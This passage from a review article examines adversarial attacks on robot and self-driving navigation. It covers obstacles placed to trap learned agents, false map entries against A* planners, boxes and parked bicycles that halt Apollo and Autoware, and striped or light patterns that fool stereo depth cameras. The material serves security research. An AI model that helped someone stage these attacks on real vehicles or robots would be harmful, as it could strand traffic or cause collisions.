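Here $T$ is the time taken, $\varepsilon$ is the longest time that counts as normal, $d$ is the straight-line distance from the agent's final position to the goal, and the weights $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ add up to 1. Any score above zero is a success for the attacker.

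The paper doesn't give the weights or the time threshold, but it lists results for 16 altered maps. The agent failed to arrive in 12 of them, arrived after 85, 94 and 109 seconds in three, and arrived after 8 seconds in the one unsuccessful attack. The scores for the three late arrivals exactly fit a threshold of 30 seconds and a time weight of 0.25.

With the same numbers, nine of the 12 failures to arrive are consistent with a recorded time of about 50 seconds. If that was the time limit, some agents recorded as lost may only have been slow, though it is odd that other agents had up to 109 seconds. The times are also in seconds of computing rather than steps, so they can't be used to calculate SPL or to separate the unavoidable detour from the agent's extra travel.

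Wang, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *A Training-based Identification Approach to VIN Adversarial Examples*, compared the paths that a value iteration network, a neural network with a built-in planning step, produced before and after an attacker added obstacles. According to a later survey, *Adversarial attack and defense in reinforcement learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019), Wang's group sorted the results into four categories: the new path fails to reach the goal, forks, makes a detour or stays the same.

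### How often the baffles worked

Chen, Niu and colleagues tested the attack on ten map sizes and averaged the results over 1,000 random maps of each size. The attack succeeded for 91.91 to 96.59 percent of the baffles. Ilahi and colleagues misreport the lower figure as 99.91 percent. They also list the attack as one made during training, although it targets agents already trained on the unaltered map.

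The percentages have a strange property. In most rows of the table below, they equal a whole number of successes on a single map.

| Map size | Baffles per map | Reported success | Successes on one map that would give this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 18 | 94.44% | 17 |
| 20 × 20 | 38 | 96.59% | None |
| 30 × 30 | 58 | 94.83% | 55 |
| 40 × 40 | 78 | 95.15% | None |
| 50 × 50 | 98 | 94.90% | 93 |
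| 60 × 60 | 118 | 93.22% | 110 |
| 70 × 70 | 138 | 93.48% | 129 |
| 80 × 80 | 158 | 92.77% | None |
| 90 × 90 | 178 | 92.70% | 165 |
| 100 × 100 | 198 | 91.91% | 182, if rounded down |

An average over 1,000 different maps would rarely match one of these fractions, and seven matches out of ten are very unlikely to be chance. Some of the figures may therefore come from one map per size. The full experiment would also have required 1.08 million runs. At 50 seconds each, running them one after another on a desktop computer like the one the study describes would have taken about 20 months, though many runs may have been much shorter. The results still show that baffles often defeat these agents, but they are weaker evidence about how the success rate changes with map size.

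In most of the failed attacks, the baffles were close to the start or the goal. The study doesn't explain why. Training runs began at the start, so the agent may have practised most there and learned what to do from more of the nearby cells. Near the goal, a few random moves may be enough to reach it. The survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues reports a similar rule from an earlier attack on value iteration networks, where an obstacle was less likely to change the path the closer it was to the destination, and obstacles near turning points did the most harm.

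### Would any obstacle have done?

The study has no control with randomly placed obstacles, so it can't show how much of the damage came from the choice of position. It also doesn't report how often the agents reached the goal on unaltered maps.

There is some reason to suspect that A3C agents are fragile to changes of any kind. In *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) trained a version of A3C to find goals in simulated mazes from first-person images. Agents tested with the same maze and goal they had trained on took close to the shortest path. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes and tested on 100 new ones showed no sign of using what they had seen of a maze to get back to the goal faster. Changing the wall textures made little difference to them, since they had trained with random textures. A new maze is a much larger change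 than one baffle, so these results don't show that a random baffle would work as well as a chosen one.

Vemprala and Kapoor (2020) ran a more informative test in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*. In a simple two-dimensional problem, they placed a single obstacle in each cell of a grid in turn and recorded whether a planner could still find a path. The planner failed for some positions and succeeded for others, sometimes only after many more iterations. Testing an A3C agent in the same way would show how much the gradient band improves on a random choice of position.

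In their one comparison, Chen, Niu and colleagues remark that a robot using Q-learning, an older method, went around the added obstacles and reached the goal. They present this as proof that a route to the goal was still open, and they give no figures. Whether it also shows that Q-learning is more robust depends on how they trained and tested the Q-learning robot, which they don't describe.

Q-learning keeps a table with a score $Q(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every cell $s$. After each move, it corrects the score:

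$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the move, $s'$ is the cell the robot ends up in, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. If the robot keeps learning during the test, every bump against the baffle lowers the score of that move, until a different move has the highest score. The robot would also get around the baffle easily if it had trained on the altered map. The A3C agent had trained only on the original map, and its network apparently stayed fixed during the test. A fair comparison would give both robots the same training and then stop both from learning.

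Other work from the same research group suggests that Q-learning is also vulnerable. According to the survey by Chen, Liu and colleagues, an attack on Q-learning predicted which added points would disturb the robot on maps of 28 by 28 cells, with a precision of up to 70 percent. Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018) looked for vulnerable points in the training of a DQN, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network, in *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training*. The survey reports that the attack became less accurate as training went on, and that the agent eventually settled on a path despite the obstacle. This suggests that training with the obstacle may matter more than the choice of algorithm.

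### An obstacle that exists only on the robot's map

A* is a search algorithm that finds a route on a map without any training. It starts from the robot's position and repeatedly extends the most promising route found so far, which is the one ending in the cell $n$ with the lowest

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n).$$

The term $g(n)$ is the distance travelled to reach $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left to the goal, such as the straight-line distance. If $h(n)$ is never too high, A* returns a shortest route whenever a route exists.

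Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tried to delay a robot that plans with A*. Their attacker knows the map and the robot's position and goal. The attack computes the robot's planned path, tries an obstacle at each step along it, rerunning A* each time, and keeps the position that gives the longest new path. An obstacle elsewhere would leave the planned path open, so the attacker doesn't need to try other positions. This is shortest-path interdiction with a single obstacle, sized to force a detour without closing every route.

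In the tests, malicious software adds an obstacle to the robot's cost map, the grid the planner uses to work out where the robot can drive. The false data enters at the map, after the sensors. Because no physical obstacle is in the way, the robot's whole detour counts as excess, as it does with an image perturbation.

In a simulated warehouse, the robot drove from the centre to each of 23 goals three times with the attack and three times without it. A real four-legged robot then did the same on three small maps.

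| Test | Average delay | Average delay as a share of normal time |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse (simulated) | 17.78 s | 36.01% |
| Tunnel (real robot) | 10.07 s | 86.08% |
| Turn (real robot) | 0.23 s | 1.75% |
| T-wall (real robot) | 1.57 s | 9.65% |

The real robot's average delay was 32.49 percent. On average, the real delays were smaller than the simulated ones in both seconds and percent, although the paper's summary calls them "even more pronounced." Only the tunnel showed a larger percentage delay on the real robot, because the false obstacle forced it onto a completely different route. The 0.23-second delay on the turn could be ordinary variation, since each condition had only three runs and the results table gives no measure of spread, but the paper reports a 100 percent success rate there.

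In the warehouse, the success rate was 91.3 percent (21 of 23 goals). The search for the best position runs while the robot is moving, so the obstacle sometimes appeared too late to have an effect. In the earlier example of a building with two corridors, every position in the short corridor gives the same new path. The attack switches to a later position only if that position gives a longer path, so it would keep the earliest one, which the robot might already have passed.

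Szvoren and colleagues don't report the effect of a randomly placed obstacle. Their attack already computes the new path length for every obstacle position along the route, so averaging those lengths would have given a useful estimate without computing any more paths.

### Why a search goes round and a learned policy may not

Suppose a robot's goal is six cells to the east on an open grid, and an attacker builds a three-cell wall directly in front of it, centered across its path. The shortest way around takes ten steps: two to the side, six east and two back. Once the wall is on the robot's map, A* finds this route, so the attack adds four steps.

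Now suppose an agent learned every cell's distance to the goal before the wall was there, and always moves to the open neighbour with the shortest learned distance. It can't go east, so it moves to a neighbour seven steps from the goal. From there, the best open neighbour is the cell it just left, which is six steps from the goal. The agent moves back and forth between these two cells forever, even though it reads the wall correctly each time.

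An A3C agent chooses actions by probability instead of following a table of distances, but it learned those probabilities on the old map, so it can get stuck in a similar way. An occasional unlikely action might eventually take it around the wall. This would explain why some agents in the study by Chen, Niu and colleagues never arrived and others arrived very late, although nobody has tested this explanation on those agents.

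The planner in *Stubborn* recomputes its path after every action, but it can still fail to find a route if the free space is narrow compared with the cells of its map. After ten steps without moving forward, the robot stops relying on the planner, turns left or right and tries to move forward. A false or badly drawn obstacle on the map could also prevent the planner from finding a route through an open corridor.

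Some planners with no learned components can also fail when a path is open. Vemprala and Kapoor study planners that start from a rough trajectory and improve it in small steps, guided by the slope of a cost function. An obstacle can make the slope ambiguous, so that it doesn't determine which side to pass on. In this respect, such a planner is closer to the trapped agent than to A*, because it follows local slopes instead of comparing whole routes.

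### A robot disturbed by someone it can ignore

The A3C agent received accurate information about the baffle, but the baffle also blocked its path. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) tested an agent that nothing was blocking. Their simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person walks around across a road that neither can cross. The person has no bearing on the robot's task. The robot receives the exact positions of itself, the person, the boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each of them is holding, so it has no image to misread.

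The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per step for up to 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO while the person took random steps. For each robot, they then trained three adversaries to control the person, rewarding them whenever the robot lost points.

All the robots scored close to the maximum of 6 when the person moved randomly, but an adversary lowered the average score by up to 126 percent. The drop can exceed 100 percent because a robot that never finishes loses 2.5 points in step penalties. In a typical failure, the person loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot froze on its way to the second box until the episode ended.

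The adversaries also worked against robots they had not trained with, and one did more damage to another robot than that robot's own adversary did. An attacker could therefore train an adversary against a substitute robot. This transfer also suggests that the robots shared a weakness, and Lim and Soh looked for its cause in how the robots were trained. The people in training moved by random steps and covered little ground, so the robots had rarely seen anyone in the places where the adversaries stayed.

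They then trained robots with a person who walked more naturally, picking a random direction and keeping to it for 5 to 15 steps, and who covered much more of the available space. The new robots averaged between 5.27 and 5.60 points against every adversary, and the effect was no longer apparent. The network's weights for the person's position had not shrunk to zero, so the robots hadn't simply learned to ignore the person. It is unclear from the paper whether the adversaries were trained anew against these robots. If they weren't, a new adversary might still find another weakness.

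The randomly moving person is a weak control, since the original robots had trained with that behaviour. A person who happened to stand still in the same corner might have made them freeze just as well. If so, the attack would only require finding a situation missing from their training, and the same could be true of the baffles.

### What accurate perception would not fix

Better image recognition would not have helped any of these robots. Lim and Soh's robots had exact coordinates, and the A3C agent had correct readings of the cells around it, yet both chose bad actions. The A* planner chose well based on its map, but the map contained a false entry that came from software rather than a misread image.

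These were small networks in very simple worlds, so we can't infer from them how often a camera-guided agent fails for the same reason. An experimenter could test for this in a modular robot by replacing its estimated map with the true one and repeating the run. If the robot still failed beside the added box, the fault would lie in its planning or control.

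## Obstacles that stop driving software, in planner tests and on the street

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that would make self-driving software stop the car. They gave the three planners they tested the exact position and size of every object near the car, so misread images could not cause a stop.

### The layer that decides whether to stop

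In a self-driving car, a third layer called the behavioural planner usually sits between the global and local planners. It decides whether the car should keep going, stop, change lane or pull out to pass a parked truck. These decisions are mostly local, but they can affect the whole trip. A missed lane change may make the car miss its turn and need a new route, and the car won't reach its destination if the planner never lets it leave a stop sign.

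In 2022, the behavioural planners in industry-grade systems generally consisted of hand-written rules, according to Wan and colleagues. Learned planners were still experimental, and developers found them hard to debug and to hold to safety rules. Many of the hand-written rules compare a distance with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is too low, the car may hit something, and if it is too high, the car stops when it could have driven on. A crash can kill people and ruin a company's reputation, while a needless stop usually delays the car by a few minutes, so programmers have good reason to choose cautious thresholds.

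An attacker can exploit that caution with things people often leave beside roads, such as cardboard boxes and parked bicycles. Co-author Qi Alfred Chen says in a statement from his university, UC Irvine (2022), that vehicles can't tell whether an object is there by accident or on purpose. The paper calls the result a semantic denial of service. The program keeps running normally, but the car stops or gives up a manoeuvre it needs to finish its trip.

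### Searching for needless stops

A box in the middle of the lane should stop a car, so the researchers first had to define which stops are needless. They wrote rules called planning invariants. Each one names a driving situation, sets limits on the objects around the car and states what the car should do as long as the objects stay within those limits. For following a lane, the rule is

$$\big(\forall x\in O:\ C(x)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,\text{Stop}.$$

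Here $O$ is the set of surrounding objects, and the condition $C(x)$ depends on the type of object. A stationary object must be completely outside the lane. A vehicle must follow behind the car or keep to another lane. A pedestrian must be off the road and, if walking, not heading towards it. If every object meets its condition and the car still stops, the planner has broken the rule. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook, and covered eight situations, including intersections, lane changes and parking.

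PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs to find faults. It starts from a recorded moment of normal driving in a simulator and adds objects at random, moving any that break the limits to a permitted position. It then runs the planner, keeps the most promising arrangements, varies them and repeats.

The planner's output alone gives little sign of which arrangements are promising, because it stays at "go" until it changes to "stop". PlanFuzz therefore also reads the numbers that the code compares to reach its decision. For example, if the code stops the car when the free width of the lane is less than the width of the car, an arrangement that cuts the free width from 2.6 to 2.3 metres counts as progress, even though the car still drives on.

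In a comparison of search methods, PlanFuzz with this guidance took an average of 46 seconds to find each fault. A version that placed objects at random within the same limits also found all the faults, but took 208 seconds on average. For one fault, involving a lane change, random placement was almost as fast, taking 21 seconds instead of 19. A standard fuzzer with neither the guidance nor the limits found no faults in 24 hours.

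The random version is the closest test here to the random-obstacle control that the grid-map studies lack. It shows that harmful positions are common enough for a random search to find. It doesn't show how likely one carelessly dropped box is to stop a car, because each search could try many arrangements and started from a situation where PlanFuzz had already found a fault.

### Nine faults in two systems

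Wan and colleagues tested versions 3.0 and 5.0 of Baidu's Apollo and version 1.14.0 of Autoware.AI, both open-source systems that can drive a real car. The evaluation started from 28,789 recorded planning moments, although the paper's introduction gives 11,912. PlanFuzz found nine faults, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. The researchers confirmed that the seven Apollo faults were also in version 6.0, the latest at the time.

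| Situation | Added objects | Planner's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane (Apollo) | Objects beside the lane | Treats the lane as too narrow | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane (Autoware) | Objects beside the lane | Treats every path as blocked | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane (Autoware) | Cars in neighbouring lanes | Treats every path as blocked | Emergency stop |
| Changing lane (Apollo) | A car following behind | Treats the new lane as occupied | No lane change |
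| Passing a stationary vehicle (Apollo) | An object in front of that vehicle | Treats the vehicle as part of a queue | Permanent stop |
| Passing a stationary vehicle (Apollo) | Boxes beside the road | Treats the view ahead as hidden | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights (Apollo) | A pedestrian standing off the road | Treats the pedestrian as in the way | Permanent stop |
| Traffic lights (Apollo) | A pedestrian leaving the crossing | Treats the pedestrian as approaching | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
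| Stop sign (Apollo) | Bicycles parked off the road | Treats the bicycles as waiting traffic | Permanent stop |

The bicycle fault comes from how Apollo handles four-way stops, where vehicles leave in the order they arrived. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that got there first and waits for them to go. Its test for whether a bicycle is in a lane allows a distance greater than the width of a motorway lane, so bicycles parked off the road are also put on the list. The car can eventually go if only one vehicle or bicycle is left on the list, but two parked bicycles keep it waiting forever.

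The fault with the walking pedestrian comes from a piece of geometry. Apollo stops for a pedestrian near its path if

$$\mathbf v\cdot(\mathbf c-\mathbf p)>0,$$

where $\mathbf v$ is the pedestrian's velocity, $\mathbf p$ is the pedestrian's position and $\mathbf c$ is the car's position. The expression is positive whenever the pedestrian is getting closer to the car. Someone who has finished crossing and walks along the pavement in the car's direction meets this condition without any intention of stepping back into the road.

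Wan and colleagues consider only one of the nine faults a likely coding error. To decide whether it is safe to pull out past a stationary vehicle, Apollo measures how much of its view each obstacle hides. It doesn't reset the measurement between obstacles, so two small boxes can count as one obstacle that hides most of the view. A patch could fix this. The other eight faults come from thresholds and rules that work as written, and relaxing them might make the car less safe.

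The researchers checked every fault by hand and report no false positives, meaning that each stop broke one of their rules. Whether a stop was really a mistake depends on whether the rule is right. The rule for standing pedestrians is debatable because it counts stopping for anyone off the road as a fault. Many human drivers would stop for a person standing at a crossing, though they wouldn't wait there forever. The case for calling a stop a mistake is stronger when the software waits for a parked bicycle as if it were about to move.

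Neither the paper nor UC Irvine's statement reports a response from the developers of Apollo or Autoware. Other researchers have continued to test Apollo. *SafePlanner* (2026) presents another guided fuzzer for Apollo's planner and notes that planning failures often develop over several frames, which makes it hard to find the step that caused them.

### Two boxes beside an empty lane

Two cardboard boxes, one on each side of a single-lane road, are enough to trigger the simplest of the nine faults. To check whether the lane is wide enough, Apollo adds a safety margin of 0.4 metres to each stationary object beside it. If a margin reaches into the lane, Apollo moves the lane's edge on that side inwards. It treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the width of the car.

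The narrowest urban lanes that Wan and colleagues consider are 2.7 metres wide. With a box just outside each edge, the remaining width is

$$2.7-2\times 0.4=1.9\ \text{metres}.$$

Apollo's default car is 2.11 metres wide, so it stops, although it could have driven between the boxes with about 30 centimetres to spare on each side. A human driver might slow down but probably wouldn't give up the trip. Apollo requires the same clearance at any speed, and the researchers suggest reducing it at low speeds.

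Autoware's margin is three times as large, so the same fault affects wider lanes. Wan and colleagues ran the complete Autoware system, including its perception and control software, in a simulator. The car detected the boxes and stopped about 10 metres short of them. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never move.

The researchers also ran a test with a real car. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove a Lincoln along it. The car had a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Autoware located both objects correctly from the lidar data, and its planner output a stop decision in every frame.

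A person was driving the car, so the planner's output had no effect on it and the test was not closed-loop. The stops in the paper happened in simulation, although UC Irvine's photo caption describes a campus course for testing the reactions of driverless cars. Autoware also detected the objects without a camera. The test shows that the planner makes the same mistake with real sensor data, but not how a camera-guided car would behave.

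Unlike most added obstacles, these boxes are outside the lane, so the unavoidable detour is zero, as it is with an image perturbation. The software also perceives them accurately, so the whole failure comes from the policy, as it did when Lim and Soh's robots froze because of a person who wasn't in their way. Better perception wouldn't help. In fact, if Apollo had failed to detect one of the two boxes beside the 2.7-metre lane, it would have calculated a free width of 2.3 metres and driven on.

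### When the planner can't stop

Vemprala and Kapoor mainly studied a moving obstacle. In their simulations, an attacker's robot flies near a target robot and tries to spoil its planning. The target chooses the trajectory $x$ that minimises

$$w_d J_d(x)+w_c J_c(x,a).$$

$J_d$ measures how far the trajectory departs from the desired kind of motion, for example by being jerky, and $J_c$ is higher when the trajectory comes close to an obstacle. The weights $w_d$ and $w_c$ set their relative importance. The obstacle positions $a$ include the attacker's own position, so the attacker changes the target's planning problem every time it moves. The target knows the map and the attacker's position exactly.

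The attacker tries to slow the planner's step-by-step search for the minimum of a function. A standard measure of the search's difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the function's largest curvature to its smallest near the minimum. If the ratio is 100, a step short enough to be safe in the most curved direction covers only 1 percent of the remaining distance in the least curved one. Plain gradient descent would then need about 230 steps to reduce that distance to a tenth of its original length. The planners in these tests use faster methods, but a high condition number can slow those too.

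The attack is black-box, so the attacker can't calculate the condition number. Instead, the attacker watches how sharply the target swerves and moves to the side opposite whatever the target is avoiding. Vemprala and Kapoor tested this against two planners for small drones, Loco and Fast, and ran Fast with two solvers. The conservative setting gives more weight to avoiding obstacles. The table shows the outcomes as percentages of 100 trials per setting on a map crowded with obstacles.

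| Planner and setting | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, attacker | Hit a fixed obstacle, attacker | Hit the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco, default | 98 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Loco, conservative | 99 | 53 | 45 | 2 |
| Fast (L-BFGS), default | 84 | 11 | 86 | 3 |
| Fast (L-BFGS), conservative | 100 | 52 | 46 | 2 |
| Fast (SLSQP), default | 88 | 16 | 82 | 2 |
| Fast (SLSQP), conservative | 100 | 44 | 48 | 8 |

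In nearly all the failures, the target hit a fixed obstacle already on its map. The failure was in local planning, where the planner chose an unsafe path for the next stretch. Vemprala and Kapoor also ran a control that most of the other obstacle studies lack, in which the second robot flew in a random straight line. The target still reached its goal in 90 percent of these trials. They don't say which planner they used for this control, but the target's success rate was far lower in every result under attack, so the attacker's choice of position clearly mattered.

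It is less clear that the condition number was the reason. The number sometimes rose sharply during attacks on Loco, but the attacker's rule also tends to move the attacker into the gap that the target is swerving into. The target could then get trapped between the attacker and a wall, whatever the condition number. Vemprala and Kapoor mention trapping as another way for the attack to work, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

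On a second map with few obstacles, collisions were rare, but the planners needed more steps to find a path. In one sample trial, 40 percent of Loco's planning rounds took more steps than its longest round without an attacker, as did 30 percent of Fast's. A real robot has to finish planning before a deadline, so the extra steps might force it to slow down or continue on an old path. The simulation recorded each trial only as an arrival or a collision, so the results don't measure how often the attack would cause a delay.

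More caution made these robots safer under attack, with the conservative setting raising Loco's success rate from 10 to 53 percent. In Apollo and Autoware, by contrast, the attack exploited cautious planning. Much of this difference probably comes from what each machine does when its planner can't find a safe path. The cars stop, but the simulated drones fly at a constant speed and can't stop. If a real drone hovered whenever its planned path was unsafe, many of these collisions would presumably become halts.

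The two studies also differ in what the attacker needs. PlanFuzz reads the planner's source code, which the developers of a commercial car would normally keep secret, although anyone who knew about a fault could place the boxes. The attacker in the drone study only watches the target move. *Occluding the Solution Space* (2026) presents an attack on robot arms that doesn't query the planner. It uses a view of the scene and public information about how the arm moves to place a few obstacles where they block the arm's possible motions. A vehicle is a harder target for this method than an arm on a fixed base because the vehicle's surroundings change as it drives.

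### Obstacles outside the field of view

Szvoren and colleagues, who attacked a robot's A* planner with a false obstacle, describe two other attacks in their review of earlier work. In a planner-failure attack, someone makes small changes to the surroundings so that the planner can't find a valid path. If the robot waits for one, it stays still. In a blind-spot attack, someone puts an obstacle where the robot's sensors can't detect it, so the planner's path avoids every known obstacle but runs into the hidden one.

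A camera can miss an object because something is in front of it or because the object is outside the frame. For example, a camera half a metre above the floor that sees down to 30 degrees below the horizontal can't see any floor closer than about 87 centimetres. If a robot turns sharply round a corner, a low box on the other side may enter that area without ever appearing in an image. If the robot keeps a map of what its camera has seen, the map may still include objects that have left the frame, but it won't include this box.

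The robot can also see the box too late. At 1 metre per second, a robot that brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If the box comes into view 80 centimetres ahead at a blind corner and the robot has no room to swerve, it will hit the box even if it recognises it instantly. It could have stopped if it had approached the corner at 0.89 metres per second or less, assuming negligible reaction time. Slowing down at every blind corner is a defence, but every trip then takes longer, even without an attacker.

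According to Szvoren and colleagues, the two attacks raised failure rates to as high as 95 percent and collision rates to as high as 90 percent, with only minor changes to the surroundings. They credit these results to Wu and co-workers, but the title in their reference list describes a path-planning algorithm for unknown environments, which doesn't match the attacks. They also omit the test conditions and the failure rates without an attack. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed, although the blind-spot mechanism is easy to understand.

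### Cones and robotaxis

Robotaxis in service have also got stuck near harmless objects. Wan and colleagues describe a passenger's video of a Waymo car that stopped in a construction zone beside traffic cones that weren't blocking the road. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a roadside assistance team eventually had to come. The trip took over ten minutes longer than it should have, and other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. Other videos show Waymo cars stuck in a car park with nothing else moving nearby, and stuck at an intersection, blocking traffic.

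The researchers don't describe any of these stops as the result of an attack. They suspect a planning fault in the cone incident because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but note that there is no official report on the cause. The display is limited evidence because it doesn't show everything the planner uses. An outdated map or a mistaken remote instruction could leave the car stuck while the display looked right. The incident is also limited evidence of how a camera-only car would behave, since Waymo's cars, like most robotaxis, don't rely on cameras alone.

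In San Francisco in 2023, people stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. The cone moves with the car, so the car can't drive around it. The cone is also close to the sensors. A bystander can't tell whether the car stopped because it detected an obstacle, because the cone hid part of its view or because it was programmed to stop when something touched it.

People can exploit a car's caution without placing an obstacle. Wan and colleagues cite reports from Waymo, Uber and Volvo that human drivers "bullied" their self-driving cars. One of Waymo's cars had trouble pulling away from stop signs because passing drivers took advantage of its caution.

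Incidents like these show that ordinary objects and behaviour can hold up a commercial vehicle. They also show the work needed to end a stop, which simulations leave out. Autoware's stop in the simulator was permanent because nobody was there to intervene. A stop in service lasts until someone gets the car moving, and remote operators can't always do that quickly. The Waymo car needed two calls and a visit from a road crew.

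The videos can't show how often this happens, because passengers are much more likely to post a video of a car that gets stuck beside cones than of one that drives past them. To estimate a rate, a company would have to count how often its cars passed similar objects without stopping. It could also test whether the cones caused a stop by replaying the car's logs with the cones removed from the list of detected objects and checking whether the planner drives on.

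Street videos are even less useful for detecting image-perturbation attacks on vehicles. A video would show a car behaving strangely on an ordinary road, which a software fault could equally cause. An investigator would need both the images the driving software received and a trustworthy copy of what the camera recorded, or evidence that someone had broken into the system.

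## Tests with real cameras, robots and vehicles

In the simulated attacks on images, the network received exactly the pixel values the attacker had computed. A physical pattern reaches the network through a lens, a sensor and image-processing software, which each change it. Physical tests include these steps but differ in how far they follow an attack's effects. Most record only a perception error, such as a wrong distance. Some record a wrong action or command, and very few record a failed journey.

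### What a pattern loses on the way to the network

Suppose an attacker prints a faint pattern on a wall, whose light parts reflect 2 percent more light than its dark parts. If a camera responds in proportion to light and records the wall at a brightness of 200 out of 255, the light and dark parts differ by 4 levels. In a dim corridor where the camera records the wall at 20, they differ by 0.4 of a level, which rounding and sensor noise would mostly hide.

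A longer exposure brightens the image but also blurs it. If a robot turns at 30 degrees per second during a 20-millisecond exposure, the middle of a 256-pixel-wide image with a 90-degree field of view smears by about 1.3 pixels, which blends neighbouring light and dark pixels. Compression discards more of the fine detail. The pattern also shrinks with distance, and it looks half as wide from 60 degrees to one side as from the front.

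Low light and changes in angle or distance can also make strong printed patterns fail. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground vehicle with two cameras towards a pair of patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and recorded about 144 pairs of images per test. They had optimised one patch pixel by pixel and built the other from a structured pattern. In low light, the error score for distance estimates stayed above 0.4 with the structured patch but fell close to 0 with the pixel-optimised one. The score does not measure driving errors. Zheng (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, notes that flat patches also work poorly across different angles and distances, and covers a whole vehicle with a texture instead.

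Imperceptible noise would presumably do worse than either patch because it starts with much less contrast. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) write in *CHAI*, a study of misleading signs, that attacks based on small changes to the input often fail under real-world noise and changing conditions.

### Reaching the lens or the data

The robot's movement doesn't smear the image of a mark on the lens, but the attacker has to touch the camera, and fine detail in the mark would still blur. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) presents an attack that needs no fine detail, only a scratch that spreads light into a streak across the image. In one test, the researchers applied the scratch to one of the two cameras in a commercial stereo device. Where the streak appeared, the device reported a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. Such an error could make a robot brake unnecessarily,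 but the test measured only distance.

An attacker can instead add the noise after the camera, which requires access to the robot's computer or the connection to it. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) describes an outdoor test of this on a wheeled robot and a drone. The robots estimated their position by comparing ten camera frames per second with 500 stored images. The researchers computed perturbations in advance and injected them into the onboard software once per second. The attacks increased the position error, measured against GPS, on six routes.

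The test used real robots on real streets, but the perturbation was added to the camera images in software. It shows that an intruder with access to the software can disrupt localisation on a working robot, but not that someone standing beside the route could. The outcome is again a perception error, because the researchers scored the estimated position and not whether the robots reached their destinations.

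### How stripes change a distance

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and estimates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images. The shift, called disparity, is larger for nearby objects. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the lenses and $d$ is the disparity in pixels, the distance to the object is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}.$$

To measure $d$, the software has to find the same point in both images. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, calls this the most critical and challenging step, because any mismatch causes an error in the reconstructed scene. Repetitive patterns make mismatches likely, since several places in one image look like the same place in the other.

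The size of the error follows from the spacing of the pattern. Stripes that are $p$ metres apart on a surface facing the camera appear $fp/Z$ pixels apart in the image. If the software matches a stripe to one that is $k$ stripes away from the right one, it changes the disparity by $k$ times that amount, and the estimated distance becomes

$$Z'=\frac{fB}{\frac{fB}{Z}+k\frac{fp}{Z}}=Z\,\frac{B}{B+kp}.$$

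For example, the lenses might be 30 centimetres apart and the stripes 10 centimetres apart, on a surface 10 metres away. A mismatch by one stripe makes the surface appear 7.5 metres away if $k$ is 1 and 15 metres away if $k$ is −1. A mismatch by two stripes makes it appear 6 or 30 metres away. The nearer readings create a false obstacle in free space. The farther ones are more dangerous, because a robot could start braking too late for a real obstacle. Nothing in the world has moved in either case, so the transition rule does not change.

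Practical software can also use details other than the stripes, such as the edges of a patch, to find the right match. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a nearby surface seem distant. They found that repeating a texture worked in digital tests but did poorly as a patch in the physical world. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which produces stripes, made the patch much more effective. They then optimised the stripes and the texture together, and report that the result also fooled Intel RealSense depth cameras in real conditions.

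Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models and found that repeated patterns could mislead all of them, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026). When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle in a driving scenario, the perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

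The university's announcement gives no distances. It mentions a real vehicle at a closed test site, apparently in connection with the team's defences, but doesn't specify whether a car driving itself braked. The reported outcome is therefore a perception error large enough to cause a wrong action, not a measured change in a car's journey. Rampazzi also points out that the errors can happen without an attacker, because ordinary objects such as fences have regular stripes.

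Light can produce the same two errors. *DoubleStar* (2021) describes a two-lamp attack in which the software matches the glare of one lamp in the left image with that of the other in the right image. Depending on which pair it matches, the lines of sight cross close to the camera or far behind the lamps. In one test, lamps 9 metres away produced a false object much nearer to the camera. Matching the other pair produced a distant reading that hid the real obstacle.

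*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tests a texture that covers a vehicle and is designed to make it merge with the background in the distance estimate. The tests used simulations and real stereo cameras. The paper reports that the texture led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning when run through a complete set of perception software. The reported errors therefore extend beyond distance estimates to the planned path, but not to a vehicle's actual movement.

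### When the error goes into the map

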